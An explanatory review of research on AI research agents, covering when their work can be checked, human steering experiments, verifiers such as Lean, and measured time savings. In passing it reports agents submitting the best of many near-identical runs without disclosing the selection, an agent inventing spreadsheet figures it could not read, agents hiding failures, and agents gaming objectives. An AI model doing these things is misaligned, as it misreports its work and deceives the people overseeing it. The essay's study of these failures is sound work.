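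A score makes progress easier to measure, but an agent that tries many versions can improve its score by luck. Jr. AI Scientist modifies its method up to 50 times and stops when a version beats the original. If none of the changes really helped, but each had an independent 5% chance of beating the original by luck, there would be a 92% chance of at least one apparent success in 50 attempts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researchers removed the effect of improper selection. To prevent this, a lab can keep a separate set of test problems and score only the agent's final choice on it.

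### Does reliability depend on the stage or on the check?

The stage of a research project does not explain where agents are reliable. Agents can make good decisions when a score settles which option is better. For example, an agent that searches for a faster way to train a model has to decide repeatedly what to try next, and agents have beaten people at this. But when ChatGPT judged whether trials had randomised their patients properly, which is part of gathering and assessing evidence, it was wrong more than 40% of the time.

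A benchmark of short research tasks is also evidence against the idea that agents become steadily less reliable as tasks move from execution to judgement. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 82 tasks that people find easy but agents often get wrong. The best agent passed 68% of them. It passed 10 of the 13 tasks that called for independent judgement, such as recognising a dead end, but only 8 of the 14 hands-on tasks. There were too few tasks to show that agents are better at judgement, but agents did reasonably well on judgements when a test determined whether they had succeeded, as it did for every task in this benchmark. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to recognise dead ends without such a test.

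How easy a job is to check therefore explains the results better than its stage does, but agents still fail at some jobs that are easy to check. Both agents in the shadow evaluations exceeded the page limit, although anyone can count pages. Missing files and records were the most common failure in *Into the Unknown*, although an agent could have compared its files with the list of requirements. In the engineering, a crash stops the work until the agent fixes it, whereas nothing stops an agent from submitting a paper that is over the limit. The check also has to be independent of the work. Claude Fable 5 checked its list of runs, but the check contained the same omission as the schedule.

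The agents' first hypotheses don't fully fit this explanation, because the graders thought they were good even though nobody could check them in advance. Perhaps a hypothesis only has to be plausible to impress a reader, while a conclusion also has to be right. The available checks also differ between kinds of claim. In the evaluation of *Kosmos* (2025), an AI system for scientific discovery, evaluators tested claims about data by attempting the analysis themselves, and claims about the literature by searching it. But they had to judge from the report alone whether the system had interpreted its results correctly.

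None of these studies varied the stage and the ease of checking separately, and they used different models and standards, so the comparison is only suggestive. The lab in the maths-training project can still use it when choosing what to hand over first. An agent could decide the settings for each training run if the lab scores the final version on problems the agent has never seen. The lab should be more careful about letting an agent search alone for papers that contradict the lab's hypothesis, because the researcher might never hear of a paper the agent missed.

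## Does human steering improve what research agents produce?

Agents working alone tend to stay with weak ideas and stop before they have the evidence they need. Kirgis and colleagues saw both faults in the agents they tested. A person who reads the work along the way could correct them. In most studies that compare the two approaches, agents with some human steering produce better work than agents alone. But the gains are mostly modest and the samples small, and few studies measure what the person would have achieved without the agent.

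### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required AI to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of it. Authors declared how much of the work people and AI had done at each of four stages: hypothesis, experimental design, data analysis and writing. Three AI reviewers scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then read the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48.

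Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved people more. But papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage were almost as common among accepted papers (55.3%) as among submissions (56.7%). Converting these percentages into approximate counts separates three groups:

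| AI's share of the work | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 59 | 7 | 12% |
| More than half at every stage, but below 95% at one or more | 84 | 19 | 23% |
| Half or less at one or more stages | 110 | 21 | 19% |

(The percentages fit 47 accepted papers, one fewer than the conference accepted.)

The nearly autonomous papers were accepted less often than the other 194 (12% against 21%), but four more acceptances would have brought them to the average. If the AI's share made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance more than one time in ten. The middle group did best, but its lead over the last group amounts to about three papers, which is weak support for the idea that a little human input is enough.

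The authors also chose and reported their own level of involvement. People who leave everything to an agent may care less about the result, or may have picked a question because an agent could handle it. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* gives the declared shares for each paper and stage alongside the review scores, so other researchers can look for such patterns.

Another complication is that AI reviewers decided which papers human experts would see. Among the 79 papers that experts read, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.73. If human steering mainly made papers more important, and the AI reviewers could not recognise importance, the acceptance rates would understate its benefit. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, the astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who helped review the submissions, calls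 the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

Human involvement did not reliably catch simple errors either. An automated check searched the web for every reference and found nothing suspicious in 111 submissions (about 44%), but it could not match at least one reference in the other 142. Those 142 must include at least 83 of the 194 papers with more human input, even if they also include all 59 nearly autonomous papers. Some of the unmatched references may be real but hard to find, but people who helped with a hypothesis may not have read the bibliography. Human checking did catch an error in another case. According to Science News, one team's AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in San Francisco's towing fees, and a human author found the mistake by going back to the original source.

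### The same system with and without a person

A fairer test compares the same system with and without human steering. Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent Laboratory*, using a set of agents that take a person's research idea through a literature review, experiments and a report. In autonomous mode, the person supplies only the idea. In co-pilot mode, the person also reviews the work after each subtask and either lets the agents continue or has them repeat the subtask with notes.

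Outside reviewers gave the co-pilot papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the autonomous papers. Scores for technical quality and soundness rose, apparently because of the human feedback, while scores for significance and contribution hardly changed.

There were 15 autonomous papers but probably only about eight co-pilot papers. Each researcher produced two, and the group averages all fall on quarter points, which suggests there were four researchers. With eight papers, a reviewer who raised one score from 4 to 6 would move the average by 0.25, almost half of the reported gain. The researchers rated the experiments in their own co-pilot papers 2.38 out of 5, whereas other reviewers had given 3.2 to autonomous papers from the same model. They found it hard to get the agents to carry out exactly what they had in mind, and a reader with no plan of their own would not feel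 that disappointment.

In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a person and a GPT-4o agent shared a workspace, and either could edit the work or send a message at any time. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 66% of 50 sessions on writing a related-work section (95% interval 53% to 79%) and 74% of 50 sessions on analysing a data table (62% to 86%). However, people may favour a text that follows their own suggestions.

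Freedom over timing also seemed to help. In a smaller test with 20 data analysts, 70% preferred it to having to take turns with the agent. Their ratings of the work itself barely differed (0.81 against 0.79 out of 1).

Steering can also stop work from getting finished. Shao and colleagues ran many more sessions with a language model playing the user and a limit of 30 steps. On data analysis, GPT-4o with a simulated user delivered a result in 89% of cases, compared with 99% for the agent alone. The analyses it delivered were slightly better, at 0.434 against 0.408, but if a missing analysis counts as zero, the agent and simulated user together score 0.387 and the agent alone 0.404. The same reversal occurs with the other three models. On related-work sections, the pair still scores higher with three of the four models. Sessions with real users always produced a finished result, but 65% of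 them had communication failures, such as an agent that gave no sign of what it was doing.

Human steering can improve average results while making some projects worse. *HAS-Bench* (2026) varied how much influence the human side had over an agent on coding and research tasks. Average results improved at the highest level of influence, but in coding the extra influence rescued 19 tasks and broke 6. In research it rescued 8, and the net gain was smaller.

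Steering may also help more when the agent is doing badly. In *PaperClaw* (2026), an autonomous paper and a steered one both scored 7.0, while an autonomous run that stalled before producing any measurements scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* concludes that steering mainly improves the weakest runs. This is plausible, but a comparison of a few papers can't establish it, and the two that tied were on different topics.

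### Early direction or late correction?

In the maths-training project, a researcher could help at the start by insisting on harder test problems and several training runs per method. Or they could wait for the draft and remove any claims that the results don't support. Liu, Qiu and colleagues compared these two kinds of help directly in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026). Their system turns an idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. They tested it on ten machine learning topics under seven schedules of human input. The advice was scripted rather than given live, and the advice for a given stage was the same in every schedule that included it.

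Liu and colleagues report the share of valid papers that scored at least 5 out of 10. The last column below instead gives these papers as a share of all ten topics, because a run that produces no usable paper is also a loss for the lab.

| When the advice came | Stages with input | Valid papers | Mean score | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Early: literature screening, hypotheses, design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
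| Late: analysis, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Literature screening, design and final check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| All six early and late stages | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| The boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early-only and late-only advice each produced three acceptable papers. Late advice had a higher mean score only because that average leaves out the four topics with no valid paper. Combining early and late advice worked better than either alone, even with the same total of three stages.

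The details suggest why early and late advice would work well together. On one topic, early advice cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system had time to run. Late advice limited the conclusions to what the system had measured, but could not supply missing measurements. If the agent in the maths-training project trains each model only once, a researcher reading the draft can delete the claim that worked solutions help, but still won't know whether they do.

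Another topic was how to test a model on small samples. Without advice, the system reported exactly zero bias for all eight methods it compared. Its automatic check for invented numbers passed the paper because the zeros were real output. With scripted advice at all six stages, which included an instruction to check that the methods produced different results, the paper's score rose from 4 to 8.

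These results are less certain than the table suggests. The late-only schedule is identical to the autonomous one until the experimental results are available, and most invalid runs failed because they had no usable measurements. Its lower number of valid papers (6 against 8) is therefore probably due to chance, and chance variation of that size could easily hide or create a difference between early and late advice. In a separate test, keeping the best of three autonomous runs per topic gave a mean of 5.62. Liu and colleagues caution against comparing this with the single runs in the table, but it suggests that a lab should rerun the agent before asking a researcher for advice.

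The scoring is also a concern because, on the topic with the zeros, the scores came from the system's own final quality check, which is one of the six stages where the script gave advice. AI judges can be generous in any case. Schmidgall and colleagues' automated reviewers gave the autonomous papers 6.1 out of 10, while people gave them 3.8. When Liu and colleagues used detailed rubrics to grade only the experiments, on 25 topics, advice raised the score from 0.596 to 0.648 out of 1, a much smaller gain than for whole papers.

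It is also odd that advice at every stage did worse than advice at six stages, since it included those six. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the extra approvals, which they think added noise without information, but it could also be due to chance. The number of interventions in each schedule is unclear too, because the paper's text reports 19 for the six-stage schedule and 29 for the every-stage one, while its table reports 6 and 23.

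Other reports describe people stepping in halfway, which none of the schedules tests separately. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), progress stalled, and a person told the agent to prioritise new structures over further tuning, without saying which structures. The agents in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a study of finding relevant telecom support tickets, also favoured small local improvements over larger redesigns and often needed "babysitting" when something broke. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) recommend a detailed plan at the start and regular reviews afterwards. In their experience, agents stay on unproductive paths too long, especially when the plan lacks detail. These accounts come from practice, without controlled comparisons, but they are consistent with what Kirgis and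 colleagues report about where agents get stuck.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor early direction or late correction alone, but the argument for early direction is stronger because it can change what evidence the agent produces. Intervening a few times both early and late has the best support, although with ten topics even the difference between seven acceptable papers and two is only borderline significant. An experiment would need about 90 topics per schedule to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 50% one. At the $3 to $15 per run that Liu and colleagues report, testing two schedules would cost at most $2,700 in model use, but paying researchers to give the advice live would cost far more.

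### The missing comparison with the person alone

All these experiments compare a steered agent with an autonomous one, but synergy also requires the pair to outperform the person working alone. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, measured people and agents separately on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, writing and other computer work. Three freelancers did each task, and four agents did all of them.

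On tasks where both the agents and the freelancers succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents with known costs cost $0.94 and $2.39 to run. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some agents hid their failures. One could not read the figures in scanned receipts, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet without disclosing this.

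The freelancers could choose whether to use AI. Those who gave it single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI, and those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the output. The slowdown figure appears to rest on about three people, because AI featured in about 12 of the 48 freelancers' workflows and only a quarter of those freelancers gave it the whole task. Wang and colleagues add that these people may have been less skilled to begin with.

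One demonstration in the study did pair a person with an agent. The agent had failed at a data analysis because it could not get past finding the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the pair finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is a good example of early help, but the researchers already knew where the agent would get stuck. A person watching a new project often won't, because agents rarely report that they have departed from their instructions. When Wang and colleagues had a model summarise agents' activity, the summary could still describe an agent as extracting data from receipts when the agent was inventing the entries.

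| Study | When people stepped in | Measure of effort | AI alone tested? | Person alone tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | At any stage | Declared share of the work | Not on the same questions | No |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | After every subtask | Agents' running time and cost | Yes | No |
| Shao and colleagues | At any time | Actions and messages | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | At scripted stages | Number of interventions | Yes | No |
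| Wang and colleagues | Before the agent's analysis, in the demonstration | Working time | Yes | Yes |

Without the last column, steering can look successful even when it wastes a researcher's time. Agent Laboratory took about an hour and cost $7.51 to produce a paper with the model the co-pilots used, but those figures exclude the time people spent reading and writing notes. The co-pilot papers averaged 4.38, while accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 averaged 5.85. Accepted papers are not a fair baseline, because they are a selected group and often take months. A fairer comparison would be with what the same researcher could have produced alone in the time spent steering.

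## Can checking keep up with what agents produce?

Much of the time people spend steering an agent goes into checking its work. Delegating work saves time only if checking a result is faster than producing it, and the saving is useful only if the check catches most of the errors that matter. The gain from more autonomy therefore depends on the *verifier*, the person or process that checks whether a result is right.

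*Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, calls this principle *verifier-matched autonomy*. How autonomous a system looks means little until we know how reliably, cheaply and quickly its claims can be checked. In the maths-training project, the lab can check in seconds whether the agent's code runs, but it needs a night of computing to check whether worked solutions raise test scores. An expert might need several days to check whether the method is new, and could still overlook a paper. Under this principle, the same agent can reasonably have a lot of autonomy over the code and very little over the claim of novelty.

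The paper calls the main danger *closure failure*, in which research looks settled before anyone has adequately verified its claims. A finished manuscript with charts and references looks settled, and an agent can now produce one in hours.

### From proof checkers to a model's own opinion

Ding and colleagues rank verifiers by strength. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements, and human judgement and the opinions of AI models are near the bottom. The table gives an example of each.

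| Verifier | A claim it could check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A theorem about the training method follows from its assumptions | The formal statement may not mean what the lab intended |
| Executable test | The new model solves more unseen problems | The problems may be too easy, or may have leaked into the training data |
| Physical measurement | A drug blocks scarring in liver cells | The instrument may be faulty, or people may misread its output |
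| Expert opinion | The result is new and important | Experts disagree, get tired and miss things |
| The model's own judgement | Any of these | The model may repeat the mistake it made in the work |

The liver example comes from Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, used decades of expertise to pick two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. Co-Scientist, the company's hypothesis-generating agent, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to show that the agent chooses better than Peltz, but the results do show why measurements should count for more than opinions.

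Measurements need interpretation too. The A-Lab team reported that its robotic laboratory had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how the lab had identified them. Self-evaluation is at the bottom of the ranking. According to the paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

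Ding and colleagues find that the available checks are strongest in the middle of a project, where code runs and produces numbers, and weakest at the start and end, where someone has to decide whether an idea is worth studying and whether the result is real. This may be why agents' reliability seems to depend on the stage of research.

A verifier can fail by passing a wrong result or by rejecting a right one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets a formal goal for verifiers, which is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions they reject below a small limit.

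How much the lab can trust a result that passes a check also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a check passes 95% of right results and rejects 95% of wrong ones. If 90 of an agent's 100 results are right, about 86 right results and fewer than one wrong one will pass, so more than 99% of those that pass are right. If the agent makes 100 speculative guesses and only five are right, about five right and five wrong ones will pass, so only half of those that pass are right. A lab that has its agent try many more ideas therefore needs a stricter check as well as a faster one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* warns that a weak verifier lets false lemmas (intermediate results) accumulate until they ruin the run.

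Cheap checks can reduce the work left for expensive ones. *VeriLoop* (2026) tested this on 16 folders of research output, seven of which contained defects such as subtle bugs, contradictory arithmetic or unsupported causal claims. Fixed rules, which cost nothing to run, flagged five of the seven. An AI auditor caught the other two and passed all nine clean folders. But the rules flagged one of the five only incidentally, and automatically blocking every folder with a numerical warning would have rejected two clean ones, so the system sends those warnings to the auditor. Seven defective folders are too few to give a reliable catch rate, and the test did not measure how many defects the rules would catch in new material.

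### What developers leave for others to check

A reader can check an agent's result much more easily if its developers release what they used to produce it. Ding and colleagues recorded what was public for 24 runnable research systems:

| What the developers disclose | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the results they report | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or records of the runs | 9 (38%) |
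| How the system checked that its output was new | 9 (38%) |

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run. Without it, another lab that reruns the maths-training code will get somewhat different scores, and won't know whether the original run was lucky or the released code differs from what the agent used. It could train each version of the model ten more times, which tests the claim better than reproducing one score but takes much more compute.

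Ding and colleagues did not try to run the released code, so the share of systems that can be rerun may be below 83%. Seeds may not be enough to reproduce a result either, since companies update and withdraw the models that agents use. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, argues that agents' ability to propose ideas has outpaced the infrastructure for verifying them. It recommends recording the model version, settings, prompts, retrieved sources and computing environment behind each result.

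Nine of the 24 systems use their results to decide what to do next. Seven of these rely on an internal or automated signal, such as a benchmark score or the verdict of an AI reviewer. For an eighth, Claw AI Lab, the only evidence is the developers' claim. Only CAMEO, a materials platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, uses an outside measurement to guide the next experiment. ChatBattery, a newer system, also has an outside test, in which a laboratory synthesises the battery material it finally proposes, but this happens too late to guide the search.

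The seven loops that Ding and colleagues call "mechanical" may be less of a problem than the word suggests. If the goal is to train a model faster, a timer measures almost exactly what the lab wants, and outside measurement would add little. The internal signal is a problem when it stands in for something else, as when an agent revises a paper to satisfy an AI reviewer but the lab wants to know whether the finding is true. The count also covers only published systems found in a search up to June 2026, so it can't show how common outside measurement is in newer or unpublished ones.

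### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The strongest verifier, a program that checks formal proofs, has supported a great deal of autonomy. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only after someone has written out every step in a formal language. Mathematicians expected that to take years for this theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

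Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions about priorities, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

The proof depends on about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a single false one could invalidate it. If the agents had been 99.99% reliable on each theorem, with independent errors and no checker, the chance that every theorem was right would have been only 5%. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to rely on the agents' accuracy.

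The agents still made mistakes, and they used weaker checks than Lean's to avoid wasting time on false statements. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued for one case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. Without that second review, the agents would probably have wasted effort but not produced a false theorem, because Lean would have rejected the proof.

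Even with a strong verifier, Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which statements depend on which others. The platform checks statements one at a time, so the whole proof also went through a separate recheck and two external checking programs. One of these programs confirmed that the formal statement matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library. This check matters because a proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement.

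Even proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company used a bug in Lean to produce a fake proof of the same theorem. For a piece of text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but its compiled code returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The trick works only if the proof relies on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not rely on this trick. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

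Few research projects could copy the Fermat project, because its agents were following a known proof and every step could be put into a form that Lean checks. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting. Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Automatic checking would save people from looking for errors, but they would still need time to understand the results.

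### What is a check worth?

Most research has no proof checker, so errors can accumulate. Suppose an agent carries out a project in ten steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of projects. If a researcher checks every step and repairs 80% of the errors, each step is then right 99% of the time, and the whole project about 90% of the time.

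If the agent saves the researcher eight hours, ten half-hour checks use up five of them. A quicker check might be more worthwhile. The table also includes one that takes five minutes and catches half of the errors.

| Check after each step | All ten steps right | Hours saved, after checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 8 |
| Five minutes, catches half of the errors | 78% | 7.2 |
| Half an hour, catches 80% | 90% | 3 |

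The best choice depends on how much time a wrong result would waste. If it would waste less than about 5 hours, the lab does best without checks. Between about 5 and 33 hours, the quick check is best, and above that the thorough one is. For example, the lab may not need to check a comparison that it will rerun next week anyway, but it probably needs the thorough check for a result that three colleagues will build on.

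A single final check that caught and repaired 80% of faulty projects would raise the success rate to 92%, slightly better than ten checks along the way, but the researcher would usually need more than half an hour to find and repair an error at that stage. The error could be in any of the ten steps, and repairing an early one could mean redoing everything after it.

The calculation also optimistically assumes that researchers never spoil a correct step while checking it, and that they check the tenth step as carefully as the first, though people's attention tends to fade when automation usually works.

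### How much time is left after checking?

Field studies of software development give some idea of the net time saved. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). One of the researchers told Fortune that most developers had to spend a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code, even when it was generally useful. Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for answers.

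That result is out of date, since the tools were from early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the estimates probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

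METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoided the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a large improvement between models, though the pilot doesn't show how either compares with no AI. The results were also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time a script. The same improvement in a model might save less time on a question whose answer takes a week to check.

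Other estimates of the saving are higher but less reliable. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven METR staff would have needed for their tasks without AI. The estimates implied that AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks, but METR treats this as a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far people's impressions had differed from measurements before.

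Scientists also report large time savings. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists and found an average saving of nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* adds that, of the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it still gains more than five hours. By the scientists' own estimates, then, checking seems to reduce the benefit without eliminating it. The respondents came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI.

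The same survey suggests that saving time on some tasks is creating work elsewhere. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. An agent can suggest a hundred drug candidates in an afternoon, but the cells used to test them still take as long to grow. Automated laboratories may help, though they are expensive and suit only some fields. A growing backlog may still be useful, since a lab with more ideas to choose from may pick better ones to test. But when many ideas remain untested, their number is a poor measure of how much faster science is progressing.

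In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. This is sensible, since plausible errors are hardest to spot in expert work. The scientists may also have checked some of the other two thirds outside the chat, which the messages don't show.

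### Is human review a bottleneck or a form of guidance?

If agents keep getting faster, the speed at which people can review their work may limit the pace of research. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* quotes Anthropic's prediction that once people only review code, and can't review it as quickly as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development." On this view, the obvious remedy is to automate more of the reviewing.

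*Human-Guided Agentic Research* objects that calling review a bottleneck makes people look like an obstacle to remove and casts them as inspectors who see only finished work. It proposes that people guide the research while it is under way. The essay distinguishes research with a defined goal, where people can test whether an agent has reached it, from open-ended research that follows a promising direction. In open-ended research, there may be no signal that the work has gone off course, and one unnoticed error can invalidate every line of research that branches from it. The further the work has gone, the harder it is to trace the problem back to the decision that caused it.

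The two views apply best to different work. Nobody needed to read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof to know it was correct, and having people review every line would have added years for little benefit. But no program can determine whether the lab should abandon worked solutions and study something else. The essay proposes a research agenda and offers no experiments showing that better guidance improves results. It also reports that researchers already have trouble managing a handful of agents and miss cases where the agents game their objectives. Guidance takes attention too, so it can become as much of a bottleneck as review.

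A lab can reduce the load by checking a random sample. Suppose its agent produces 200 comparisons a week and each takes half an hour to check. A researcher working 40 hours on checking alone could check 80 of them. Checking a random 40 would take 20 hours and leave the other 20 for deciding which comparisons are worth running. If two of the 40 were wrong, the lab would estimate an error rate of 5%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 17%. But the sample can't show which of the 160 unchecked comparisons are wrong, so the researcher would still need to check any result the lab planned to build on.
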